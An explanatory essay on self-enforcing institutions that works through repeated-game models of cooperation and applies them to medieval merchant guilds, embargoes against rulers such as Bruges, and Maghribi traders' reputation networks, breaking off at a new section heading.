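# Self-enforcing institutions and whether AI governance can do without an outside enforcer

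## What does it mean for an institution to enforce itself?

A self-enforcing institution is a set of rules and expectations under which each party does best by complying, as long as the others comply and respond to breaches as expected. It has no external enforcer, such as a court or a state, with the power to punish those who break the rules. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain how medieval merchants could trade under foreign rulers and why governments obey their own constitutions. Some now ask whether rival states could hold one another to limits on AI in the same way.

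Self-enforcement matters even where courts and police exist, because the people who staff them need a reason to do their jobs. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, took this problem from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over unfaithful wives because nobody could trust the guards either. A second set of guards could watch the first, but they would need guards too, and Hurwicz notes that this chain cannot usually go on forever.

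Yet plenty of rules do get enforced, so the chain must stop somewhere. Hurwicz described several ways it can. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", have scruples and the power to act on them. Voters can throw out the supervisors of a corrupt police force, even though the same police guard the voters. Guards can also watch one another in a circle: guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. In another of his examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials ran a sting operation. The arrests advanced those officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they needed no special virtue to act.

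In all of these cases, somebody at the end of the chain complies although nobody above forces them to. A theory that does not explain why this person complies has not explained enforcement. In *Institutions*, Greif and Kingston (2011) criticize the economist Yoram Barzel's account of the state on these grounds. In his account, subjects create a ruler only after arranging a way to overthrow him if he becomes predatory. Barzel assumed that this arrangement would work, which on Greif and Kingston's reading only pushes the problem of enforcement back one level.

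### Rules and equilibria

Much of the literature follows the economist Douglass North in defining institutions as the rules of the game in a society, and treats enforcement as a separate activity that takes resources. Greif and Kingston instead define an institution by what people actually do and expect. Their example is the 65-mile-per-hour speed limit on Massachusetts highways, which drivers widely ignore. Police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68, and drivers respond to what they expect the police to do rather than to the posted limit.

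Such a stable pattern is called an equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. Hurwicz explicitly denied that every equilibrium enforces itself, because analysts often compute the equilibrium over the legal moves only. For example, honest bidding may be an equilibrium among the legal moves in a sealed-bid auction, but a bidder may still gain by bribing the auctioneer. An agreement enforces itself only if compliance is an equilibrium of the "true game", which includes every feasible move, legal or not.

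A related term, incentive-compatible, describes a single rule that each party has an interest in following. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, credits the concept to a 1972 paper by Hurwicz and divides it into two requirements. People must want to report honestly what only they know, and they must want to act as the plan requires when nobody controls their actions. A scheme that charges citizens for a public park according to how much they say they value it fails the first requirement, because everyone gains by understating that value. A treaty that requires declarations as well as limits must meet both requirements.

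The economist Lester Telser turned this into a test for agreements. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser 1980), a party stops complying if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. No outsider decides whether a violation took place, assesses damages or imposes a penalty. Telser (1987), under the same title, adds that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement once it discovers the breach. The strength of that sanction depends on how much the agreement was worth to the party that broke it.

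### A worked example

Suppose two parties, A and B, deal with each other once every period. Each can keep the agreement (cooperate) or break it (defect). The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet only once, A should defect. It gets 5 rather than 3 if B cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if B defects. B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

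In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, there are several equilibria and each player wants to match what they expect the others to do. Once Americans expect one another to drive on the right, they keep doing so without any threat of punishment, because a driver who switches to the left risks a crash. Agreements of this kind are hard to start but easy to keep. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both sides may willingly sign an agreement and then break it right away.

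Repetition changes the calculation. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff next period is worth today (higher means more patient). Suppose each party cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. A party that keeps the agreement earns 3 in every period, which is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

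A party that cheats earns 5 once and 1 ever after, worth $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Complying is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 3 \ge 5 - 4\delta, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

In Telser's terms, a party that cheats gains 2 today and loses 2 in each later period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, those future losses are worth exactly 2 today, so the party is indifferent between cheating and cooperating. A harsher threat would not deter cheating any better here, because a party can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting.

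So far the victim has noticed the breach at once. Now suppose cheating goes unnoticed for three periods. The cheater collects 5 three times before the payoff drops to 1. Multiplying everything by (1−δ), to turn totals into averages per period, gives

$$3 \;\ge\; 5(1-\delta^3) + \delta^3, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta^3 \ge 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \ge 0.79.$$

The same calculation works for any delay of *n* periods, with δⁿ in place of δ³. The last column below restates the required patience as an interest rate, and a party that discounts the future at a higher rate will cheat.

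| Periods before the victim notices | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Highest discount rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 6% |

Slow detection, then, makes an agreement more demanding without making it impossible. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, proved a much more general version. If news of each move arrives at most K periods late, patient parties can still sustain whatever they could sustain with immediate news, by waiting until the news must be in before they respond. The cost is that they play as if their discount factor were only δ raised to the power K+1. (Three unnoticed periods correspond to K = 2, because news that arrives in time for the very next move counts as no delay.)

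### What the example depends on

The parties must expect to go on dealing with each other. If both know which period is the last, they will defect in it because they have no future cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) treats this as the classic result for a fixed end date, but notes that people in experiments often cooperate through long finite games. One explanation it discusses is that a small doubt about the other side's payoffs or rationality can give each side a reputation worth keeping. An uncertain end does less harm than a known one. A 10% chance each period that the relationship ends multiplies the discount factor δ by 0.9.

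"Patience" therefore depends on circumstances as well as temperament. A government that expects to lose office next year may heavily discount a treaty's future effects, even if its ministers are far-sighted.

The threshold also depends on the gain from a single breach. If the payoff for cheating a cooperator rises from 5 to 21, the threshold becomes (21−3)/(21−1), or 0.9, even with immediate detection. If one successful breach leaves the victim unable to retaliate, no amount of patience will sustain cooperation, because the cheater faces no punishment and can get more than the cooperative payoff of 3 in every round.

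Greif and Kingston point out that "cheating" has no natural definition, so the parties must agree on what counts as cheating before anyone can detect or punish it. Those who would retaliate must also know whom to punish and when, and have the means to do it, and the offender must not be able to escape.

Faster information can make cooperation harder. A lower interest rate, shorter periods between moves and quicker reports all have the same effect when monitoring is perfect. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) finds that this equivalence fails when the parties see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct. A lower interest rate still helps, but when the rate is already small, shorter periods and quicker reports reduce the scope for cooperation. The usual intuition is that parties can tell cheating from bad luck more reliably over a longer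 stretch of evidence, while a party that reacts to every noisy report will keep punishing the innocent.

The threat must also be credible, meaning that the party making it would find it worth carrying out when the time came. The grim strategy easily meets this condition, because once A expects B to defect forever, A's best reply is to defect forever too. Many other punishments leave the punisher worse off. For those, Fudenberg and Maskin build strategies in which a party that fails to punish becomes the next target, as does anyone who fails to punish that party, and so on. This resembles Juvenal's endless chain of guards, except that the same few players serve as all the guards. Hurwicz's circle of three guards has the same structure.

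### Too many equilibria

The general result behind the example has the odd name of the folk theorem. Rasmusen (1992) gives the loose version, that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and notes that its exact content depends on what one means by "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". Fudenberg and Maskin's version is sharper. Take any combination of average payoffs that the players could actually produce and that gives each of them more than the others can hold them down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium delivers it, including credible punishments. (With three or more players a technical condition applies, which makes it possible to reward those who punish.)

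In the example, each party can guarantee itself 1, so patient parties can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both exceed 1. These include 3 each, but also a deal in which B cheats in every fourth period and A tolerates it, for averages of 2.25 for A and 3.5 for B. At δ = 0.9, A does better to accept this deal than to revert to permanent defection. Mutual defection in every period also remains an equilibrium at any level of patience. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can enforce itself, but an institution built on exploitation or permanent hostility can be just as self-enforcing, and the theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation instead.

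A case in which each party chooses between just two plans, the grim strategy and permanent defection, shows how this changes their problem. At δ = 0.9 the totals are as follows, with A's first.

| | B plays grim | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always defects** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Grim is now the best reply to grim, and permanent defection is the best reply to permanent defection. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, so the result depends on what each party expects the other to do. If the parties are more patient than the minimum, they can tolerate some doubt about each other. With δ = 0.9, A should try cooperation if it thinks there is even a 6% chance that B will play grim. With δ = 0.6, A needs a 50% chance, and at exactly 0.5 it needs certainty. An agreement that only just meets the condition in the formula would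 therefore leave very little room for doubt.

In Greif and Kingston's account, written rules still have a role. A rule motivates nobody by itself, but people can learn from it which of the many possible equilibria the others will play.

### The temptation to forgive

Suppose A cheats once and gets caught. Under the grim strategy, both parties now get 1 per period forever, when they could have 3. A apologises and proposes that they go back to cooperating. B gains nothing from the punishment, so B has good reason to agree. But if A could foresee that B would agree, the threat of punishment never deterred A from cheating.

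Farrell and Maskin (1989) address this objection in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. A punishment is credible in the ordinary sense if neither party wants to back out of it alone, but both may still want to back out together. They also saw an inconsistency in the standard account, in which parties who believe that cooperation is sustainable abandon it for good because one of them once cheated.

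Their remedy is to design the punishment so that the victim profits from it. After a breach, the cheater has to cooperate for a while as the victim defects. With the payoffs used here, one period of this punishment gives the cheater 0 and the victim 5, so the victim prefers it to letting the matter drop. The cheater accepts it if δ is at least 1/3, because refusing only delays the return to normal dealings. The punishment deters cheating if δ is at least 2/3, because the loss of 3 next period then offsets the gain of 2 today. So cooperation survives renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. The one-period punishment requires more patience than the grim strategy (a δ of at least 2/3 rather than 1/2), but cooperation resumes afterwards.

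Not every situation offers such a punishment. Farrell and Maskin showed that when two firms that compete on price collude to share the full monopoly profit, their deal can survive renegotiation only if each gets almost a third or more. They also analysed a variant of stone-scissors-paper in which any move that holds down one player's payoff also holds down the other's, and no cooperation survives. It is therefore worth asking of any real agreement whether the injured side can gain from punishing, because people negotiate away sanctions that hurt both sides equally.

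### What self-enforcement is not

People also keep agreements for reasons that don't depend on future dealings. If A gives B's payoff more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own, it will cooperate even in a single meeting. The same holds if guilt lowers A's payoff by more than 2 whenever it cheats, or if a stronger power fines it more than 2. In each case, the one-shot game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for A.

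These motives would lead to different behaviour in the last period if the parties knew when the arrangement would end. An altruist would still cooperate, as would a party facing a reliable fine or someone with an internalised norm, meaning a rule they would feel bad about breaking even if nobody ever found out. Parties held only by self-enforcement would stop. Self-enforcement can also work by deterrence, as the grim strategy does, but the threat comes from the other members of the agreement and is therefore part of the institution. A threat from a stronger outsider is external enforcement, and the outsider's reasons for carrying it out still need explaining.

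Greif and Kingston complain that writers apply the phrase "informal rules" to ethical codes that people have internalised, to self-enforcing codes of conduct and to norms that a community polices, sometimes to all of them at once. Greif's own definition of an institution includes norms and beliefs as well as expectations about punishment. Real arrangements mix these motives, and a historian usually sees only that people complied. For example, a merchant may have paid his debts abroad because he feared damnation, punishment by the local magistrate or the loss of future business.

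## How did merchants abroad make rulers respect their property?

A medieval merchant who took his goods to a foreign port needed its ruler to protect him. But a ruler strong enough to keep off thieves and mobs could also seize the goods himself, or let the townspeople do so. In the English port of Boston, around 1241, a quarrel over an unpaid loan ended with English merchants dragging Flemish traders out of their lodgings, beating them and carrying off their silver and money. King Edward I acknowledged in 1283 that such risks kept many foreign merchants away, and that this harmed the whole kingdom. The merchants' home towns could rarely retaliate by force, because the ports were far away and the fortifications of the time favoured the defender.

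Rulers therefore had what economists call a commitment problem. They wanted to promise merchants safety because they taxed trade, but once the merchants had unloaded, rulers could profit by breaking the promise. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchant guilds solved this problem. They used "guild" to mean any organisation that supervised merchants from one or more towns when they traded abroad and could tell them all to stop. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif 2006) gives a fuller version of the argument using four games, with the merchants a little better organised in each.

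### One merchant at a time

In every period, *x* merchants visit a city and do trade worth *f(x)*. This value rises with *x* up to a peak at *x\**, which Greif calls the efficient volume. The ruler takes a share τ of the value as tax and spends a share *c* on protection, so he keeps a share τ − *c*. If he leaves some merchants unprotected, he still collects their tax and saves the cost of protecting them, and they get nothing for their goods. He can choose which merchants to leave unprotected.

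In the first game, each merchant knows only how the ruler has treated him, and a cheated merchant never comes back. This is called bilateral reputation, because only the cheated party withdraws future dealings. Greif and colleagues proved that it cannot keep the ruler from cheating at the efficient volume of trade, however patient the ruler is. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, enough patience can sustain cooperation.

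At the peak of the curve, one merchant more or less makes almost no difference to total trade, so the ruler loses almost nothing by driving one away. Write γ for δ/(1−δ), which is today's value of receiving 1 in every period from the next one on. The ruler's gain from cheating slightly more merchants, starting from none, is

$$c f(x^*) - \gamma(\tau - c)\,x^* f'(x^*) = c f(x^*) > 0.$$

The second term is the future tax he gives up. The slope *f′(x\*)* is zero at the peak, so this term is zero for any value of γ.

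For example, let τ = 0.10 and *c* = 0.04, and let trade at the peak be worth 100, so that the ruler collects 10, spends 4 and keeps 6. Suppose trade is worth 100(2*s* − *s*²) when a share *s* of the efficient number of merchants comes (the curve is only an illustration). If the ruler cheats 1% of the merchants, he saves 0.04 at once. The other 99% return and do trade worth 99.99, so he loses 0.0006 in each later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses together are worth about 0.005 today, less than the 0.04 he saved. A ruler with a discount factor above 0.985 would not cheat 1% of the merchants, but he could still gain by cheating 0.1%, because the saving would be ten times smaller and the loss a hundred times smaller.

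In the second game, up to *K* other merchants hear of each cheating and stay away too. This multiplies the ruler's loss by *K*, but at the peak that loss is still zero, and he can keep cheating if he picks fewer victims. The model leaves out some of what merchants might have learned for themselves, for instance by noticing who had stopped coming. Greif accepts that merchants had less need of an organisation wherever this kind of informal news travelled well.

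The amount of trade at stake is less clear than the proof suggests, because bilateral reputation fails completely only at the peak. On the curve above, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.5 can credibly protect half the efficient number of merchants, who bring trade worth 75. At 0.9 he can protect 96% of them and lose almost none of the value. So on these numbers a guild adds much only if the ruler heavily discounts the merchants' next visit. That may have been common, since Greif notes that bilateral reputation also fails at lower volumes when each merchant visits rarely.

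### The embargo and its leaks

In the third game a guild listens for complaints. The more merchants the ruler cheats, the likelier it is to find out, and when it does it announces an embargo to everybody. It cannot force anyone to obey. If all the merchants do obey, the ruler stands to lose his whole revenue from trade, and honest dealing at the efficient volume is an equilibrium whenever

$$c \le \gamma(\tau - c).$$

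With the numbers above, 0.04 must be at most 0.06γ, so γ must be at least 2/3 and δ at least 0.4. In general, δ must be at least *c*/τ. The ruler now compares what he saves on the average merchant with what the average merchant will bring him later, and the average merchant is valuable to him even when the last one is worth nothing. A higher tax lowers the required discount factor because it gives the ruler more to lose. If the merchants bargained the tax down to 0.05, he would need a discount factor of 0.8.

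In this equilibrium, every merchant stays away because he expects the ruler to rob anyone who trades during an embargo. The ruler would do so if he thought the embargo would continue whatever he did. Greif finds these expectations implausible, and cites Farrell and Maskin's objection to punishments that both sides would rather drop. A city under embargo has good reason to welcome the few merchants who come. It can also credibly promise them safety, because when merchants are scarce, each one's future taxes matter again.

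During an embargo, the ruler with a discount factor of 0.5 could make separate deals with up to half of the merchants and keep trade at 75. The embargo would then cost him 1.5 per period, worth 1.5 today. That is too little to deter him, because cheating everyone saved him 4. A complete embargo would deter him because it would cost him 6. A more patient ruler can credibly protect more of the merchants who break the embargo, so more trade would continue.

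Greif's fourth game therefore gives the guild power over its own members. Many guilds had a monopoly of trade in their home town, and a member who broke an embargo risked losing his share of it. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who defied the guild's ban was not allowed to sell, lodge or eat with the others, and anyone who ignored this ostracism owed a fine of 5 shillings. But Greif does not model the fourth game formally. Throughout, he also treats the guild as an automaton and sets aside what its aldermen wanted for themselves, so he explains why the ruler behaved well but not why the aldermen did.

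### From Sicily to Bruges

Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on goods from the Maghribi traders, a network of Jewish merchants, from 5% to 10%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and within about a year he reversed the increase. The embargo worked without a formal guild, but this was an easy case. The traders had a rival port to go to, and the ruler had raised the tariff on the whole group at once rather than targeting a few minor merchants.

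Genoa's quarrel with Tabriz, in Persia, only partly fits the theory. The ruler of Tabriz confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa declared an embargo. Three years later a Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and went home through Tabriz. His father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted him because he had been sick and had carried no merchandise. So Genoa did police its own merchants. In 1344 the embargo led Tabriz to promise to make good the losses, and Genoa lifted it. Genoese traders flocked back, but the ruler did not keep the promise, and robbers took goods worth 200,000 lire and killed many of the traders.

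Greif's main case is the Hansa, an association of German trading towns, and its dealings with Bruges in Flanders. The Germans in Bruges belonged to a Kontor, a trading office that any visiting German merchant could join. It could speak for the merchants in town but had no power over those at home. In 1280, after repeated mistreatment, the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg, and after two years Bruges agreed to terms. On Greif's account, the city then honoured its agreements with the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored the one with the Germans, because it had seen that the Kontor could not control its members.

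He sees the turning point in 1284. Norwegians had plundered a German ship, so the German towns stopped exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. Famine forced the Norwegians to pay. Bremen had refused to join in, and the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. When the Germans left Bruges again in 1307, this time alone, they won an agreement within two years. Bruges kept the agreement, and trade in Flanders flourished for about fifty years.

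War between England and France brought new losses, and Bruges would not pay for them. In 1356 the towns held the Hansa's first general assembly and put the Kontor under its authority. Two years later they imposed another embargo and threatened any town or merchant who broke it with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered trading privileges to Kampen, a town outside the Hansa, which accepted, and to Cologne, a member, which refused. Bruges settled in 1360. Its offers are good evidence for Greif's point about embargo-breakers, since his model predicts that a ruler under pressure would make them. It is harder to establish whether the threat of exclusion kept Cologne loyal.

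### Compensation in place of coercion

In *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, the economists von der Fehr and Harbord (2018) doubt that the threat of expulsion was enough to make towns join the Hansa's embargoes. Bremen was the only town the Hansa ever expelled for refusing to join a blockade. Its merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years, relying on their own connections in Scandinavia, Flanders and England, and applied to rejoin only in 1358. When the Prussian towns stayed out of the embargo of Flanders in 1388, the Hansa chose not to punish them. They stayed out of another embargo in 1438, and in 1451 they and Cologne forced the Hansa to weaken one. The historian Philippe Dollinger, on whom both sides rely, called exclusion a two-edged weapon, because an expelled merchant could go on trading at the members' expense.

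Von der Fehr and Harbord think that the guilds did not need to coerce anyone, because they always demanded compensation. In their model, the guild stops trade until the ruler pays for the damage. The ruler can therefore end the embargo at any time by paying, and this changes how he will treat a merchant who breaks it.

Suppose again that the ruler's discount factor is 0.5 and that he has left everyone unprotected, saving 4. The guild must demand at least 8 in the next period to cancel this gain. The ruler will pay up to 12, because the return of full trade is then worth that much to him. Suppose the guild demands 8, and half the merchants offer to break the embargo, bringing trade worth 75.

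| What the ruler does | What it is worth to him today |
|---|---|
| Protects the embargo-breakers from now on | 4.5 per period, or 9 in all |
| Taxes them, leaves them unprotected, pays the guild next period and gets full trade back | 7.5 − 4 + 6 = 9.5 |

The ruler does better to cheat merchants who break the embargo and settle with the guild. Those merchants can foresee this, so they stay at home. Most merchants who take part in the embargo will never receive any of the compensation, but they don't need it to stay away, because trading has become dangerous. The lowest discount factor at which this works is 0.4, as before. At that value, the smallest useful demand and the largest acceptable demand are both 10.

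In theory, this removes the need for a guild with coercive powers. The records confirm that the demands were real, since Bruges paid German merchants 4,111 Flemish pounds in 1360, 11,100 in 1392 and 8,000 in 1438, the last after the murder of Germans in the town of Sluis. The records fit the rest of von der Fehr and Harbord's model less well. In the model, the ruler cheats merchants who break an embargo, but Bruges courted them in 1358. The Prussian towns also kept dropping out, which they would not have done if taking part had been in each town's interest. The many defections count against Greif's theory too, because nobody punished the defectors. Even so, the embargo of 1388 ended with the payment of 1392 although some trade got through, so an embargo did not have to be complete to hurt Bruges.

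Rival guilds are another difficulty. Von der Fehr and Harbord show that if a second guild can form during an embargo and offer the ruler the amount of trade he likes best, the first guild can survive only if it already offers exactly that amount. Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, point out that most international trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, which usually competed with each other. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there.

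### Protection or monopoly?

The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues in *The Economics of Guilds* (2014) that guilds lasted because they served two powerful groups, rulers and the guilds' own members. She rejects the idea that guilds existed to make trade safe. Rulers gave members exclusive rights to trade, and members charged monopoly prices and passed part of the profit back to the rulers as payments, loans and favours. When guilds obtained promises of security, these covered only their own members, and public authorities provided the protection. Merchants outside the guilds easily got such promises too.

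Guilds could also make trade more dangerous. In 1162 about a thousand members of the Pisan merchant guild in Constantinople attacked the 300-strong Genoese guild there, fought it for two days and looted goods worth 30,000 bezants. Greif cites this attack to show why merchants abroad needed protection. That is a fair reading, but so is Ogilvie's, that merchants needed protection partly from other guilds.

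Dessí and Ogilvie add that the great majority of merchant guilds were local. Their members traded mainly in and around their own town, with privileges from their own ruler, so a foreign ruler's promises hardly mattered to them. Dessí and Ogilvie note in the long version of their paper that even in Bruges, the powerful local guild made its money by requiring foreign merchants to trade through its members.

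One model explains such guilds as a way for rulers to collect taxes. A ruler does not know whether trade is good or bad in a given year. The tax collector does, so in a good year he can report a bad one and keep the difference. The ruler would like to sell the right to collect taxes for a sum paid in advance, but collectors are too poor to pay it. A guild of merchants can pool its capital to pay the sum, and it asks for a monopoly in return.

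This bargain has to enforce itself as well, because the ruler could take the advance and then revoke the monopoly. Suppose that a good year can yield 15 in tax and a bad year 5, and that they are equally likely. The guild pays 5 in advance and 5 after trading, which gives the ruler 10 every year. A dishonest collector would leave him with, say, 8 on average. If the ruler breaks his word he gets 13 this year and 8 a year afterwards. Keeping it is at least as good when

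$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{8}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta \ge 0.6.$$

In this theory, as in Greif's model, the ruler keeps his promise because he wants next year's revenue. But in Greif's model he promises to leave foreigners' goods alone, which makes trade grow, whereas here he promises to keep competitors out, which makes trade shrink.

Greif answers that a pure cartel theory, in which guilds existed only to squeeze more out of rulers or to restrict trade, doesn't explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, or why trade grew when guilds arrived. In 1286 Catalan merchants received privileges in Sicily and the right to have a consul there, and their trade with the island expanded within months. Genoese trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a security agreement in 1161, and ran at more than 1,000 afterwards. The agreement also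 cut customs duties, but Greif thinks the cut was too small to explain the jump. He does not deny that guilds sought monopolies. He regards the two views as complementary, since a guild with a valuable monopoly at home could take that benefit away from members who broke an embargo.

Dessí and Ogilvie answer the puzzle about rulers by arguing that a foreign guild paid for its privileges and weakened the bargaining position of the local guild, which usually opposed its arrival. The growth in trade is harder for them to explain, but it gives Greif only limited support. The Genoese agreement shows that merchants came when they felt safe, but not that the threat of a guild embargo made them safe. Greif himself attributes the agreement's success to a political alliance between Genoa and the North African ruler.

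Ogilvie and Carus (2014) compare places instead. They argue that long-distance trade grew most vigorously where the authorities protected every merchant, whether or not he belonged to a guild, as at the fairs of Champagne in the 13th century and later in Bruges, Antwerp, Amsterdam and London. They call such arrangements generalized institutions, and those that favour certain groups particularized ones. Both theories can therefore explain the success of Bruges in the 14th century, Greif's by the Hansa's disciplining of the city and theirs by the city's openness to all merchants.

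This comparison does not explain why the rulers of those places kept their word. The ruler of Champagne gave a reason in 1148, when he said that attacks on merchants travelling to his fairs threatened to ruin the fairs. He was protecting future income, without pressure from a guild. Greif's mathematics suggests why this could work. Bilateral reputation breaks down because the ruler can single out merchants he won't miss. If he protects the roads for everybody or for nobody, he can't single anyone out, and any breach puts the whole fair at risk. The condition for honesty is then the one that Greif derived for a complete embargo, so a ruler who gives up the ability to discriminate may not need a guild to hold him to his promises.

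The two sides are also partly discussing different periods. Greif's claim concerns the late Middle Ages, and he agrees that the Hansa later turned to crushing its competitors. Much of Ogilvie's evidence that trade grew once guilds lost their privileges dates from after 1400, and some of it concerns craft guilds. A reviewer of her later book, *The European Guilds*, questioned whether its sources can support a conclusive verdict, since they mix recorded events with written rules and the claims of interested parties. There is still very strong evidence that guilds sought and often obtained monopolies. A few well-documented cases, such as Bruges, provide good evidence that guild embargoes made rulers behave better, but the evidence that this explains why guilds existed across Europe is weak.

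### Good for the members

Von der Fehr and Harbord ask how much trade a guild would want, which Greif's model leaves out. If a guild controls its own membership and cares about profit per member, it will stop admitting merchants well before trade reaches the efficient volume. On the curve used above, with a discount factor of 0.5, it would admit only half the efficient number. Each member would earn 50% more than at the peak, but total trade would fall from 100 to 75, and the ruler would keep 4.5 instead of 6. The guild could not profitably shrink further, because the ruler could then credibly offer protection to outsiders. A guild might still agree to admit more merchants in exchange for lower taxes, which would move the outcome partway back towards Greif's.

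Such an arrangement can be entirely self-enforcing, because the members do not want to leave and the ruler loses more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. Telser's test covers only what each party gains by staying in. The merchants the guild excludes and the customers who pay its prices are not parties to the agreement, and they cannot threaten an embargo. After 1370 the Hansa held exclusive rights over the fairs of Skåne, in Sweden. English and Dutch merchants came less often, the fairs shrank and the range of goods narrowed. In Bergen, the Norwegian crown began to cut back the Hansa's privileges after 1440. Ogilvie reports that merchants from Holland then arrived in large numbers and Norway's trade grew.

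## Can a trading community police its own members?

Merchants also had to trust one another. In the 11th century, a trader in Fustat (old Cairo) who wanted to sell pepper in Sicily could sail there with it, or send it to an agent in Palermo who would unload it, pay customs, find a buyer and send back the money. Using an agent spared the trader a costly and dangerous voyage. But the agent could keep the money, or report a lower price than he received, and the trader was too far away to check.

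Greif's best-known work, published in 1989 and 1993, is about how the Maghribi traders dealt with this problem. He argued that they relied on multilateral reputation, in which a cheater also loses the business of people he never cheated. He called the group that shared this practice a coalition. It isn't obvious why merchants would join such a boycott, since they might be willing to hire a skilled agent who had only cheated somebody else.

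### Why nobody hires a cheater

*Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord 2006) restates Greif's model with an explicit formula for the agent's wage. There are more agents than merchants, and all the agents are equally willing to cheat. An agent who cheats gains α, and an honest one earns a wage *W*. Even an honest agent loses his job with probability τ in each period, for instance because the merchant goes bankrupt or trade moves elsewhere. He then has a chance *h* of finding a new merchant in each period. A known cheater has no such chance, because every merchant expects the others to turn him away.

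Suppose, for illustration, that α is 100, τ is 0.2, *h* is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent without work earns nothing. An agent who steals gets 100 now and nothing afterwards, so the job must be worth at least 100 to keep him honest.

Now suppose that one merchant thinks of hiring a known cheater after all. The cheater has a 0.8 chance of keeping the job each period, so with discounting each period counts for 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) of the one before. If he loses this job he will never get another. The job is therefore worth

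$$V_c = \frac{W}{1-0.72} \approx 3.6\,W, \quad\text{so}\quad W \ge 28.$$

An honest agent who loses his job can expect to find another. With a 50% chance of work in each period, being out of work is worth about 0.91 of having a job, so

$$V_h = W + 0.72\,V_h + (0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.91)\,V_h \approx 8.6\,W, \quad\text{so}\quad W \ge 11.6.$$

The merchant must pay 11.6 to keep an agent honest if the agent has never cheated, but 28 if he has, so he turns the cheater away to save money. He doesn't have to feel loyal to the victim, fear that others will punish him for breaking the boycott, or think that the cheater has a worse character than anyone else.

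The wages differ only because of what happens when a job ends through no fault of the agent. If jobs never ended this way, both men would stay honest for a wage of 10, and a merchant would have no reason to prefer either.

It also depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they expect others to hire known cheaters, a cheater has the same prospects as anybody else and will stay honest for the same wage, so again nobody has a reason to refuse him. But everyone's wage is much higher, because an agent can rob one merchant and soon find work with another. With the same numbers, it takes a wage of 64 to keep him honest. Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that 12th-century Genoese merchants had expectations closer to these, relied on bilateral reputation, and needed courts to make up for its weakness.

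For the same reason, the group tends to exclude outsiders. An outsider whom no other member would hire is in the same position as a cheater, so he also needs 28, and a merchant will use him only for business worth the extra cost. In Greif's sample, 2% of the Maghribis' agents were Muslims, although people of different faiths often did other kinds of business together. In Genoa, by contrast, foreigners sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164.

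Harbord noticed that the model explains why other merchants avoid a cheater but not why his victim dismisses him. If nobody else saw the theft, the victim has no reason to expect worse from this agent than from any other. Even a slight cost of finding a replacement then makes it better to keep the thief, and agents would foresee this and steal.

Harbord's solution comes from the Maghribis' actual practice of shunning an agent only until he had compensated the victim. In the example, an agent who steals gains 88.4 (100 instead of 11.6). His future in the trade is also worth 88.4, so he is just willing to pay that much to keep it. Compensation also keeps more agents in the trade. When merchants sometimes mistake bad luck for theft, permanent boycotts gradually reduce the number of agents they will hire, until trade collapses. However, a merchant who expects compensation can gain from a false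 accusation. Harbord suggests that another Maghribi custom discouraged this by allowing any trader to cheat a merchant who was himself accused of cheating.

### Letters and lawsuits

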